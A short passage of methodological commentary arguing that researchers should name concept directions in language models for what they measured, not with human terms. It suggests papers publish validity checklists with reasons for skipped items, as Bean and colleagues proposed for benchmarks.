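The name of the direction should match the evidence. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends a label based on what researchers measured, and reserves the human term for cases where they have shown that the measure is equivalent in people and models. A direction that meets only the minimum could be called "the direction from two models' desperate stories". Bean and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers publish their checklist with a reason for each item they skipped. If papers on concept directions did the same, readers could see which rival explanations have not been ruled out.
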